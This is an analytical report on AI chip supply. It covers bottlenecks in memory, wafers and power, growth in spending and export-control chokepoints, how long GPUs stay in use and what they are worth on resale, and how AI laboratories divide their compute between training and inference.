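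Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including ASML's lithography machines. They would have little reason to do this if they could get enough memory by paying a higher price, which suggests that physical production capacity is limiting supply. New capacity takes time to build, however much money is available.

The exact capacity for making HBM is hard to determine because makers do not consistently report it separately from their other memory. Epoch AI uses revenue and market shares to estimate that quarterly HBM sales grew from $2.5 billion at the start of 2024 to $11.2 billion at the end of 2025. Some of that growth may reflect higher prices or more expensive types of memory, so the sales figures don't show how many more stacks the factories produced.

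### Wafers may be next

TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for leading-edge wafers. Because AI chips used only about an eighth of those wafers in 2025, their designers could get more by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. Epoch AI therefore thinks wafers limited production less than memory or packaging did in 2024 and 2025, but expects them to become a more serious limit over the next few years. Nvidia's Rubin moves to the 3-nanometre process, which increases competition for the newest factories. In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that AI agents were also increasing demand for ordinary processors (CPUs), whose designers are almost all TSMC customers.

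TSMC's managers said in January 2026 that the company's own wafer supply was the main bottleneck for AI, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC sells wafers, so it has some reason to tell investors that they are scarce. But it also sees its customers' orders well in advance, while Epoch AI's component data stop at the end of 2025. *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects shortages to continue into 2027 and beyond.

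TSMC has since raised its investment budget for 2026 to between $60 billion and $64 billion. About 70% to 80% of that is for advanced processes, and 10% to 20% is for packaging, testing and related work (TSMC, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). By October it had nearly 25 construction projects under way, a pace Wei called unprecedented (张, *台积电法说会*, 2026).

How long expansion takes depends on what TSMC is adding:

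- It can get more from existing factories fairly quickly, by raising productivity, converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work and moving orders between production lines.
- A new factory for an existing process takes longer. In October 2026, TSMC announced another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, which is due to start volume production in the first half of 2028. Its second Arizona factory is already built, but won't start volume production until the third quarter of 2027 because TSMC is still installing the equipment.
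- Developing a new process, building the factories and reaching high volume takes five to seven years. Wei said there were "no shortcuts".

Most of the wafers available in 2027 will come from factories that already exist or are nearly complete, and even a large rise in demand in 2026 can do little to change that.

All this expansion requires lithography machines from ASML. There is less evidence about this stage because Epoch AI's component data don't cover it. TSMC says it plans with its toolmakers well in advance and foresees no bottleneck, but it is an especially important customer and may get its machines before others do. The offers to buy machines for SK Hynix suggest that memory makers may find expansion harder. TSMC does not plan to use ASML's next-generation High-NA machines until 2030. Until then, its new leading-edge capacity will depend on ASML delivering more of the current machines.

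### Power, buildings and installation

A finished accelerator adds no computing power until it is running in a data centre. Epoch AI assumes that a processor's wafer is finished about ten weeks before the chip is sold. If it then takes one or two quarters to bring the chip into service, a wafer finished in January starts adding computing power between June and September.

Power is the hardest part of a data centre to add quickly. The Anthropic-Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100 equivalents and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. It cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. Before opening such a site, an operator needs land, permits, transformers and a connection to a grid that can carry the load. An operator that can't get the connection in time can install its own generators, if they are available.

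Newer chips need less power for the same work. From the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, the capacity of OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, while Epoch AI estimates that their computing power rose from about 100,000 to 1.7 million H100e. The power needed per million H100e therefore fell from about 2 gigawatts to 1.1. Even at the lower figure, the roughly 22 million H100e projected for the first three quarters of 2026 would need about 24 gigawatts. By July 2026, AI computing worldwide was drawing tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's load, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

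TSMC's managers played down the power problem in January, saying that the big cloud companies had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier and that wafers were the real limit. But that was in 2020 or 2021, before ChatGPT, when nobody was planning for a load of this size. The companies may have secured enough power for the chips they could get in 2026, but that doesn't show they have enough for a further 2.5-fold increase each year.

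A shortage of power also has a different effect from a shortage of chips, because owners can store chips that lack power and turn them on later, whereas chips that factories can't make never provide any computing power. But stored chips fall behind newer ones. At the rate of improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's chips, a chip that equals the best when it enters a warehouse has about 60% of the newest chip's speed a year later.

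During a power shortage, many delivered chips sit idle, so a government that counts only deliveries will overestimate the computing power a country can use today. Counting only running chips would leave out the idle ones, which could come into service within months.

### How long spending can keep growing

If chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, as Epoch AI says they have historically, then growing computing power 2.5-fold requires buyers to nearly double their spending:

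2.5 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.9

The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. Epoch AI estimates that total spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, equal to almost 1% of the world's economic output and about 3% of America's. If spending grew 1.9-fold a year from $1 trillion, it would reach about $7 trillion after three years, or almost 7% of current world output.

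The leading laboratories want to grow faster still. They have quadrupled their computing power each year partly by taking a larger share of the world's supply, which can't go on indefinitely. Once that share stops growing, Epoch AI argues, continued fourfold growth would require spending to more than double every year, which would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

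There are already signs of financial strain. Epoch AI projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Companies can borrow to cover the gap, and suppliers have begun to help arrange financing. Broadcom is working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The first $35 billion is for a 1-gigawatt project. If the rest cost the same per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost $700 billion. Lenders will provide that much only if they expect AI revenue to keep growing quickly.

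TSMC's budget is only about 6% of a trillion dollars, so buyers could in principle pay for many more factories. But TSMC has to judge whether there will be enough demand when they open. It would lose some sales by building too few, but could be left with expensive, idle factories if it built too many. Its caution therefore also limits supply. Analysts expect TSMC to keep raising its investment, and their average forecast for 2027 is $75 billion.

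Computing power would keep growing even if spending on chips stopped rising, because each year's purchases would be more powerful than the last and, for several years, would far exceed the chips that owners retire. But chipmakers would notice quickly if their biggest customers began to "pace their spending", the market analyst Zavier Wong told the news agency AFP, as reported in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). He said this might happen because of the cost of funding or because AI laboratories decided to develop new models more slowly. Such a decision by the laboratories would reduce demand for chips without any government restrictions.

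### Where governments could restrict or count chips

Export controls work best on a product that few companies make and that a rival can't soon make for itself. In the chip supply chain, advanced lithography machines fit that description best, and denying a country these machines limits its output for years. The United States still depends on foreign suppliers for most of the chain. Its control over wafers should increase as TSMC builds in Arizona, where the company now plans to invest a total of $265 billion, but the country remains more exposed in memory. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new American controls closed the market. Those stacks were worth about $1.4 billion, nearly a fifth of the world's HBM sales that quarter. Even a tight restriction takes effect late if officials give buyers time to stockpile.

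Selling chips widely is more likely to reduce the supply for other buyers when high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce. Two H200s contain about as much HBM as one B300, so every two H200s that Nvidia newly makes for China could mean one fewer B300 for another buyer.

Inspectors enforcing an international cap on AI chips would need a place to count them. Memory and packaging are better places than wafer factories, because almost all HBM and CoWoS capacity goes to AI chips. About seven-eighths of leading-edge wafers in 2025 went into phones, computers and other products, so inspectors at wafer factories would have to work out which wafers were for AI. Packaging is also convenient because TSMC does most of it, although its share will fall if Intel and others win orders. Inspectors could also compare the memory and packaging counts. A factory that received enough memory for a million chips but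 reported only 800,000 would have to account for the difference.

A cap on the output of existing factories could work within months, but a cap on new factories would take years to have much effect because so much capacity is already under construction.

Limiting power and construction is a poor way for one government to restrict a rival, because any large country can build its own power stations and data centres. Monitoring them is more useful for finding large sites, and a government can restrict them to slow construction on its own territory. The United States could delay much of the world's computing power by refusing permits, since most new AI chips go there, but some of those chips would go elsewhere unless other countries did the same.

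Control of chip production is unlikely to spread widely before the end of the decade, at least outside China, because newcomers face the same long lead times as established chipmakers. Still, there are signs that production may become less concentrated, which sceptics of chip control can cite. Samsung and Intel are trying to win customers, and TSMC is discussing the use of capacity at Terafab, a factory project linked to Elon Musk, though it insists on operating any plant it uses.

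## How long chips stay in use

How many chips leave the installed stock each year depends on how long they last. Published figures range from one year to ten, mainly because people use "lifetime" to mean four different things:

| Lifetime | Ends when | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The chip fails for good | More than six years for most well-cooled chips in older supercomputers |
| Accounting | The owner has written off the full purchase price | Four to six years, depending on the company |
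| Running | The chip's income no longer covers its running costs | Over five years for Nvidia's A100, not yet known for the H100 |
| Frontier | Developers stop using the design for the largest training runs | 2.3 to 4.5 years after the design's release |

A chip's service life, from installation to retirement, usually ends when the chip fails permanently or earns less than it costs to run. Its owner has no reason to switch it off just because its book value has reached zero or because other companies train on newer designs.

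### Failures and interruptions

The best-known failure data come from Meta, which trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) breaks down the interruptions over 54 days of that run. Meta had planned 47 of the 466 interruptions, and the other 419 were unexpected. It put 148 of those down to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. (The paper gives the 148 as 30.1% of the unexpected interruptions, but the correct share is 35%.) If each of these 220 interruptions involved a different chip, the annual rate is:

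220 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 1.34% in 54 days

1.34% × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9% a year

Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, multiplied this annual failure rate of about 9% by three to get about 27% over three years, and added that chips probably fail more often after their first year.

The GPUs in a training run work in step, so an error on any one of them can stop the whole job, which software then restarts from the last saved copy of the model. The GPU that caused the interruption may need only a reset, or it may need replacing, and the interruption count doesn't distinguish between these cases. Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, but this doesn't show how many GPUs needed replacing, because automatic tools can move a job off a dead chip as easily as off one that needs a reset.

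The 9% figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on dead chips than to an estimate. Even if each of the 220 interruptions had destroyed a chip, and chips had kept failing at that rate, about 62% would still have been working after five years.

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of records from the 1,168 Nvidia GPUs in Delta, a research system at the University of Illinois. Operators clear many serious errors by resetting the GPU or rebooting the machine. When a row of memory goes bad, the chip switches to a spare row. If the spares run out and the errors keep coming back, staff replace the GPU.

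One fault in a GPU's control processor put a machine out of action for 23 hours, but the GPU machines were available 99.5% of the time on average. Cui and colleagues estimate that much larger systems would need 5% to 20% more GPUs to cover for those out of service. Failures of this kind reduce how much work a fleet can do at any moment, but they are weak evidence of how long its chips last. Delta's A100s were also busy only about half the time, so commercial chips may be used more heavily.

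Newer chips seem to produce more errors. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that memory errors occur 3.2 times as often on an H100 as on an A100. IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). Even the lower rate is about 24% a year, far above Meta's 9%. But IBM's figure covers hardware in general, and many of the failures led to a repair by the supplier, which can mean replacing either a cable or a GPU.

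Meta also studied failures in its research clusters. According to *ReviveMoE*, Meta estimated failure times from past records and proposed finding and repairing the most vulnerable machines. This suggests that some machines fail much more often than others, in which case the average failure rate overstates the risk to a typical chip.

Records that cover a full service life exist only for older chips. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* discusses a survival study of the GPUs in Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. They sat in stacked cages cooled by cold air blown in from below. In the bottom cage, more than 95% survived three years. After six years, survival there ranged from over 90% in the lowest positions to just over 60% in the highest, so cooling made a large difference.

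The operators of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, keep their GPUs in intensive use for five or six years, busy 85% to 94% of the time. They then move the GPUs to lighter work for several more years, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). Titan's GPUs drew much less power than an H100, and no H100 has yet been in service for six years, so nobody can know yet whether the current generation will last as well.

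### Where "one to three years" comes from

Critics of AI spending often claim that data-centre GPUs last only one to three years. Goedecke traced the claim to an article by Shilov for Tom's Hardware, which repeats a social media post by Tech Fund, a pseudonymous investor. The post quotes an unnamed person who claimed to be a "GenAI principal architect" at Alphabet. This person said a GPU kept 60% to 70% busy would survive one or two years, or three at most.

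Shilov wrote that he could not verify the architect's identity and so could not fully trust the claim, but he found it plausible because modern AI chips use 700 watts or more, which stresses the silicon. Goedecke suspects that the quotation came from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer investors' questions. He has no direct proof, but similar screenshots from the same investor credit Tegus. If Goedecke is right, the architect had an incentive to sound confident whether or not he had seen any failure data.

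The claim is hard to reconcile with what operators report. Jean Zay's GPUs run at more than 70% utilization and last about twice as long as claimed. Summit, the supercomputer that replaced Titan, ran more than 27,000 of Nvidia's V100s from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found no evidence that it ever needed a second set. In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020. AWS has an interest in claiming that its hardware lasts, and it could have replaced individual GPUs inside those servers, but its statement is still better evidence than an anonymous quotation.

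### What the accounts assume

When a company buys a server, it subtracts the cost from its profit gradually, over the years it expects to use the server. Accountants call this depreciation. A $60 billion purchase of servers reduces annual profit by $10 billion on a six-year schedule and by $20 billion on a three-year schedule, though the company pays the same cash either way.

SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) describes how cloud companies lengthened their depreciation schedules. Amazon went from three years to four in January 2020, after finding that its servers stayed useful longer than it had assumed. By 2024, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had all moved to six years. They relied mostly on their experience with ordinary servers, since they made the change before the largest AI purchases.

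In 2025, Amazon went back to five years for some of its servers and networking equipment because AI technology was developing faster. Meta lengthened its own schedule the same year, to five and a half years. As of late 2025, the schedules were:

| Company | Years |
|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, CoreWeave | 6 |
| Meta | 5.5 |
| Amazon (some equipment), Lambda | 5 |
| Nebius | 4 |

Lambda and Nebius, like CoreWeave, rent out AI chips. SiliconANGLE expects the large companies to settle on five years. Many of the companies it covers are also its sponsors, which gives it a conflict of interest.

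The investor Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, thinks these schedules are far too long. In November 2025, he called stretching them "one of the most common frauds in the modern era". He estimated that the big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025). *AI Chip Lifespans*, a sceptical note from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that an Nvidia spokesperson, when asked about chip lifespans, pointed to the secondary market, where older chips go on to inference, scientific computing and other work.

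Burry and Nvidia could both be partly right. Suppose a chip runs for six years but earns most of its income in the first three. Depreciating it by a sixth of its price each year would make early profits look too high, even though the six-year lifespan is correct. Depreciation schedules are therefore poor evidence of when chips will go out of use.

### When a chip stops paying its way

Tully (2026), in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*, reports a much shorter estimate from Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates, who puts the economic life of AI hardware at about three years. By his figures, an H100 makes a profit of $36,000 in its second year and loses more than $4,400 in its fourth.

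These figures include a share of the purchase price and the cost of the capital tied up in the chip. Both matter when deciding whether to buy an H100, but not when deciding whether to switch one off, because the owner has already spent the purchase price and can't get it back by shutting the chip down. Resale value aside, the chip is worth running as long as it earns more than it costs to run.

An H100 draws about 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that to 1.4 kilowatts. (OpenAI's data-centre capacity for 2024 implies about 1.5 kilowatts per H100e.) At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs:

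1.4 × $0.08 ≈ $0.11 an hour

The average rental price of an H100 was $2.10 an hour on 17 December 2025, according to Silicon Data figures cited by Princeton CITP. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that GPU rental prices had risen about 30% that year. If the H100's price rose at the same rate, it was about $2.70 an hour by then. At these prices, electricity accounted for only 4% to 5% of the rent. Electricity would have to cost about $1.50 per kilowatt-hour to equal the December rent.

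Owners also pay for staff, space and repairs, and their chips sometimes stand idle. If those other costs were five times the electricity bill, running an H100 would cost about 67 cents an hour. If customers rented it only half the time, it would still bring in an average of $1.05 for each hour it was switched on. So an H100 already installed in a data centre is far from the point where its owner would save money by turning it off.

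### The dispute over demand for old chips

The Princeton CITP note argues that the secondary market can't support five- or six-year depreciation schedules. It says that potential buyers of used chips are a small market compared with Nvidia's sales, that they need their own data centres, and that many who have them are also trying to sell chips. Nvidia also releases a better generation every 12 to 18 months, which lowers what buyers will pay for the previous one. As evidence, the note cites H100 rents, which had fallen about 70% from a peak of more than $8 an hour, and A100 rents of $1.35 an hour. It concludes that both rents had fallen to operating cost plus a small margin.

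Rents did fall, which hurt anyone who had bought H100s expecting to rent them out for $8 an hour. But the claim about margins would require running costs of nearly $2 an hour, unless it also counts the purchase price. The A100's price also suggests that customers still wanted older chips. An A100 counts as 0.32 H100e, so its renters were paying about $4.20 per H100e-hour, twice what H100 renters paid. Some may have had software already set up for the A100, or jobs too small to need a faster chip.

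The note also predicted that once Nvidia's Blackwell chips were available in quantity, H100s in data centres short of power would be uneconomic at any rental price. The Blackwell chips arrived, but H100 rents rose. Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause is that OpenAI and Anthropic were buying up computing power to meet very fast growth in demand for their models.

Old chips looked better in 2026 than they might in other years, because demand exceeded supply and owners could find a customer for almost any working accelerator. If supply catches up, rents could fall as sharply as they did before. The evidence from 2026 refutes the idea that H100s were about to become worthless, but it doesn't show that they will earn enough in 2028 to justify the companies' depreciation schedules.

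### How scarce power can force a replacement

A chip can cover its running costs and still be worth replacing if its owner can't get more electricity. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 H100s, which use 1.4 megawatts and bring in $2,100 an hour at December 2025 prices. Goedecke cites a comparison in which Nvidia's newer B100 does five times the work of an A100 on twice the power, or 2.5 times as much per watt. If new chips had the same per-watt advantage over the H100, and customers paid the same per unit of work, the site could bring in $5,250 an hour from the same power supply.

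The extra $3,150 an hour comes to about $28 million a year, so the operator would recover the cost within four years if the new chips cost less than about $110 million to buy and install. Replacing the 1,000 H100s would then make sense even though they were all still profitable. If power were plentiful, the operator would do better to keep them and add the new chips alongside.

The case for replacing chips depends heavily on how much more efficient the new ones are. The Princeton CITP note cites an index that puts Blackwell's efficiency advantage at roughly 25-fold, which would make replacement an easy decision. A gain that large may hold for some inference jobs, but computing power per watt across OpenAI's whole fleet rose less than twofold in two years.

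Chips that one operator removes can stay in use, because a buyer with spare power can install them elsewhere. At used prices in March 2026, 1,000 H100s would have sold for about $18.5 million.

Brightman also says that only about a third of the large cloud companies' hardware spending adds capacity and that the rest replaces what they already had. This may describe how fast the equipment loses value, but it can't describe chips going out of service. If two-thirds of the roughly 22 million H100e projected for the first three quarters of 2026 replaced old chips, about 15 million H100e would go out of service. That is three-quarters of everything sold up to the end of 2025, and there is no sign of retirements on that scale.

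### How long a design trains leading models

AI developers stop using chips for the largest training runs well before the chips stop earning money. Epoch AI measures how long a chip design stays in use for leading models by its frontier lifespan, the time from the design's release to the publication of the last leading model known to have been trained on it. A model counts as leading if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

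Epoch AI matched 149 leading models to 14 commercial chip designs. It excluded the two designs used to train a leading model in the previous seven months, because developers might well use them again. Among newer designs, 95% of the gaps between one leading model and the next were seven months or less. Of the remaining 12 designs, the five released since the V100 had a median frontier lifespan of 3.9 years (range 2.3 to 4.5), and the seven older ones had a median of 2.6 years.

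Part of that increase may be because the industry has concentrated on fewer chips. The older designs were each used to train about two leading models on average, and the newer ones about nine, so the newer designs had more chances to be used for a model long after their release.

Five designs are a small sample, and several things could shift the result:

- Developers often announce a model weeks or months after they finish training it, so the true lifespans are slightly shorter.
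- Leaving out designs still in use could pull the median down, because a chip that is still training leading models after four years drops out of the sample while one that developers abandoned after two stays in.
- For 24 leading models, Epoch AI couldn't identify the chips. It worked out that 15 of these would not affect the results, which leaves nine that might.

The frontier lifespan also starts when the design is released, not when a particular chip enters service. Nvidia made A100s from 2020 to 2024. Going by the median lifespan, an A100 from the last batches had almost no time left at the frontier when it was installed. Customers still bought these chips, presumably for other work. When the lifespan ends also depends on supply, because developers can replace an old design only when they can get enough of its successor.

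Some chip designs stay in use for training longer because developers use them to train smaller models. When Epoch AI counted all the notable models in its database, it found one design still in use for training 6.5 years after its release.

### Reuse and resale

Operators retire older chips early from the largest training runs because such a run can go only as fast as its slowest part. In the Llama 3 run, Meta found that a single slow GPU could hold up thousands of others. Operators can keep using older chips for inference because users' requests don't depend on one another, so some can be answered on new chips and others on old ones.

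SiliconANGLE divides a chip's working life into three stages. The chip trains large models in years one and two, then serves users who want immediate answers in years three and four. In years five and six, it does jobs that can wait, such as processing documents overnight. These stages are rules of thumb, and the frontier lifespans suggest that training often lasts longer than two years. But the order fits what companies report. Google says it has seven- and eight-year-old TPUs that are still fully in use.

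Better software has also made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, according to a note by the research firm Alpine Macro that Ma summarises. The firm expects buyers in China to take older chips because they can't get enough new ones. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) argues that moving old chips to less demanding work makes up for much of the value they lose through obsolescence and heat damage.

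Chips can be reused without being moved. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, while the site's owner expanded its newer Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for this and part of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. A deal like this avoids one of the Princeton note's objections, because the customer doesn't need its own data centre.

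The chips that companies do sell lose value at very different rates. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, collected prices for used Nvidia chips up to March 2026:

| Chip | Price when new | Used price, March 2026 | Share of new price |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 gigabytes (2018) | $10,000 | $60 | 0.6% |
| A100, 40 gigabytes (2020) | $12,000 | $1,900 | 16% |
| H100 | About $32,000 (in 2024) | $18,500 | 58% |

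The V100 and A100 prices come from eBay listings, and few listings appear in a chip's first three or four years because the big cloud companies are still using theirs. These prices may differ from what a company would get for selling 100,000 chips at once, but they show that prices fall faster as a chip ages. The V100 still sold for about $200 in mid-2024, six years after its release, then lost roughly 70% of that value in less than two years.

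To test what such old chips can do, Cao and colleagues also built a cluster of 128 V100s entirely from second-hand parts for about $32,000 and ran it for a year. They tested each GPU before installing it, discarded the unsuitable ones and kept 10% extra to cover failures.

A V100 with 16 gigabytes of memory can't hold a model like Llama 3 70B, so the researchers split the model among as many as 80 GPUs, with one layer on each. Each GPU does its part of the calculation and passes the result to the next. The ordinary processors in the servers move the data, which leaves the GPUs free to keep calculating. This method suits old hardware because it needs only a slow connection between chips.

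Based on the price of the GPUs alone, the V100s produced about three times as much text per second per dollar as a new server with eight of Nvidia's B200s. Based on the full cost of the second-hand system, which was about $22,000 by March 2026, the V100s produced about 0.07 word-pieces per second per dollar, only slightly more than the B200s' figure of about 0.06.

The V100s also use far more electricity for the same work. Cao and colleagues estimate that, on an average power grid, second-hand systems cause over 40 times the carbon emissions of current hardware per token when running a 70-billion-parameter model, and about four times when running an 8-billion-parameter model.

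Electricity costs also explain why a V100 is so cheap. The chip draws up to 300 watts, or about 600 with overheads. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it all year costs about $420, seven times its purchase price. Eight years after its release, a V100 is worth running mainly where power is very cheap.

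## How far chip supply limits training, inference and research

The best-known AI laboratories share the world's stock of chips with everyone else. How far chip supply limits a laboratory depends on how much of that stock it can get, how it divides its chips between serving customers and doing research, and how much its researchers can do with each chip.

### Who uses the compute

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies, and neither publishes a count of its chips. Epoch AI therefore works from the power capacity of their data centres where a developer has disclosed it, and otherwise from financial filings, analysts' figures and its own study of large sites. By this method, OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Epoch AI published these estimates for five American developers in September 2026:

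| Developer | H100e, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the world's running chips if the lag between sale and operation is one quarter, and 51% if it is two quarters. In May, Epoch AI wrote that the five together probably used less than half. The later figures make that likely but not certain. They also seem to leave out the chips on which Microsoft, Amazon and Google serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers, which could add as much as 5% of the world total.

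The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because neither Google nor Meta says exactly how it divides its chips. Google assigns about half of its AI compute to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with other internal users. In mid-2025, outside analysts thought that about half of Meta's chips ran recommender systems for posts and advertisements.

The rest of the world's compute probably goes to smaller language-model developers, to companies running models they have downloaded, and to AI for images, biology and robotics. A government that counts a country's chips will therefore overestimate how much compute that country's leading laboratories have today. But owners can reassign chips to frontier AI. Meta, which made frontier AI a much higher priority in late 2025, could do this without buying more chips.

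### How long the leaders can outgrow the industry

A laboratory can get more compute because the world has more, or because it takes a larger share. OpenAI and Anthropic have done both. Epoch AI calls the remaining room to gain share "headroom" and illustrates it with round numbers. Suppose the two companies hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

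share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

Their share of the world's chips reaches 40% after about 2.4 years and 80% after 4.8. Before the end of the sixth year they would need every chip in the world, so their growth must eventually slow to the industry's rate.

The result is sensitive to how fast the world's total AI computing power grows. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year on average since 2022. But the computing power of newly sold chips has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and if sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will eventually slow to the same rate.

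| World compute grows each year | Leaders' share reaches 40% | Leaders' share reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 3.6 years | 7.2 years |
| 3-fold | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 2.5-fold | 1.5 years | 2.9 years |

If recent sales are the better guide, the headroom lasts little more than half as long as in Epoch AI's example.

The leading AI companies seem on course for another year or so of fourfold growth. OpenAI expects its data centres to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, and its computing power would grow faster because newer chips do more computation per watt. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

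The headroom isn't readily available, however, because long-term contracts tie up much of the world's rented compute. A laboratory that wants more may have to buy out the current user, which is roughly what Anthropic did when it rented all of Colossus 1. Google has also rented capacity from SpaceXAI, even though it already owns more AI chips than any other company. This suggests that Google can't get enough of its own chips running quickly.

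A rule that slows chip production won't necessarily slow the leading laboratories while they can still take a larger share of the world's compute. Suppose a production cap reduced the growth of world compute from threefold to twofold a year. OpenAI and Anthropic could in principle keep quadrupling their compute each year for about two years by outbidding other users, who would bear most of the shortage. Once the laboratories could no longer increase their share, the cap would limit them directly. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop at that point, since the world's stock of compute would still grow and laboratories can train new models on a fixed amount of compute.

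### Dividing one laboratory's chips

A chip running inference for a customer cannot run an experiment at the same time. Inference brings in revenue to buy more chips, while experiments and training produce the models that customers will pay for next year.

OpenAI's reported spending suggests a shift toward inference. Press reports put its compute spending in 2024 at about $7 billion, with about $5 billion for research and training and $2 billion for inference. In 2025 it reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute, and Epoch AI estimates that the two uses took about equal amounts of computing power. If the money was split in the same way, spending rose 1.6-fold on research and training and fourfold on inference. Research and training still got more computing power than before, but their share fell from about 70% to 50%.

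The final training run of a new model takes surprisingly little of such a fleet. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for SpaceXAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At half of peak 8-bit speed, 1.7 million H100e perform about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (1.7 × 10²¹) ≈ 290,000 seconds, or 3.4 days

No developer could do this in practice, because its chips sit in many separate buildings and most are in use for other work. But the calculation shows that a laboratory of OpenAI's size has several times the chips it needs for a record training run. Serving customers and running the many experiments that come before the run use up its chips.

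Bigger training runs also produce models that cost more to use. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was hard to serve. When it came out in February 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI had run out of GPUs, and only subscribers to the most expensive plan got the model at first. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on further training of a smaller model.

In March 2025, OpenAI rationed its new image generator after a surge in use. In August, Altman said OpenAI had better models but lacked the capacity to offer them, and Anthropic introduced weekly limits for subscribers, partly because some ran its coding tool day and night. Executives raising money for data centres have a reason to talk about shortages, so the limits, which annoyed paying customers, are stronger evidence than the executives' remarks.

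Pressure on chip supply grew in 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter, from $9 billion to $30 billion, and it reportedly doubled its spending on compute in the next quarter, from about $3 billion to $6 billion. Even with that much money, Anthropic could not order chips and have them running within weeks, which helps explain why it rented a competitor's data centre.

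Developers can ease some of the competition for chips between inference, training and research by scheduling them at different times. The Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed in 2025 that it served customers with up to 278 eight-GPU machines, but about 227 on average, and that it moved machines to research and training at night. The gain from such scheduling is limited, and it shrinks if AI agents run through the night.

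### Why memory can run out before arithmetic

Inference has two phases. The model first processes all the tokens (words or word-pieces) in the prompt at once. It then writes its answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. To avoid repeating work, it keeps a cache of intermediate results for every token so far, and it has to reread that cache for each new token.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack can read 576,000 gigabytes a second:

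500 ÷ 576,000 ≈ 0.87 milliseconds per token

All the rack's users share that reading time, but each has a separate cache. After an 8,000-token prompt, a cache takes up about 0.28 gigabytes, so roughly 1,800 caches would equal the size of the model. After 262,000 tokens, a cache takes up about 9 gigabytes, and fewer than 60 would equal the model's size. At that length, the rack spends most of its time reading caches while its arithmetic units are idle.

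Some workloads can exhaust a rack's arithmetic capacity before its memory. Reading a new prompt is mostly arithmetic, and operators can overlap it with decoding other users' answers. In the example, a rack serving fresh 8,000-token prompts reaches its arithmetic limit at about 870 users. But an agent working through a long task adds only a little text at each step to a conversation already in the cache, so it needs little new arithmetic and a great deal of memory.

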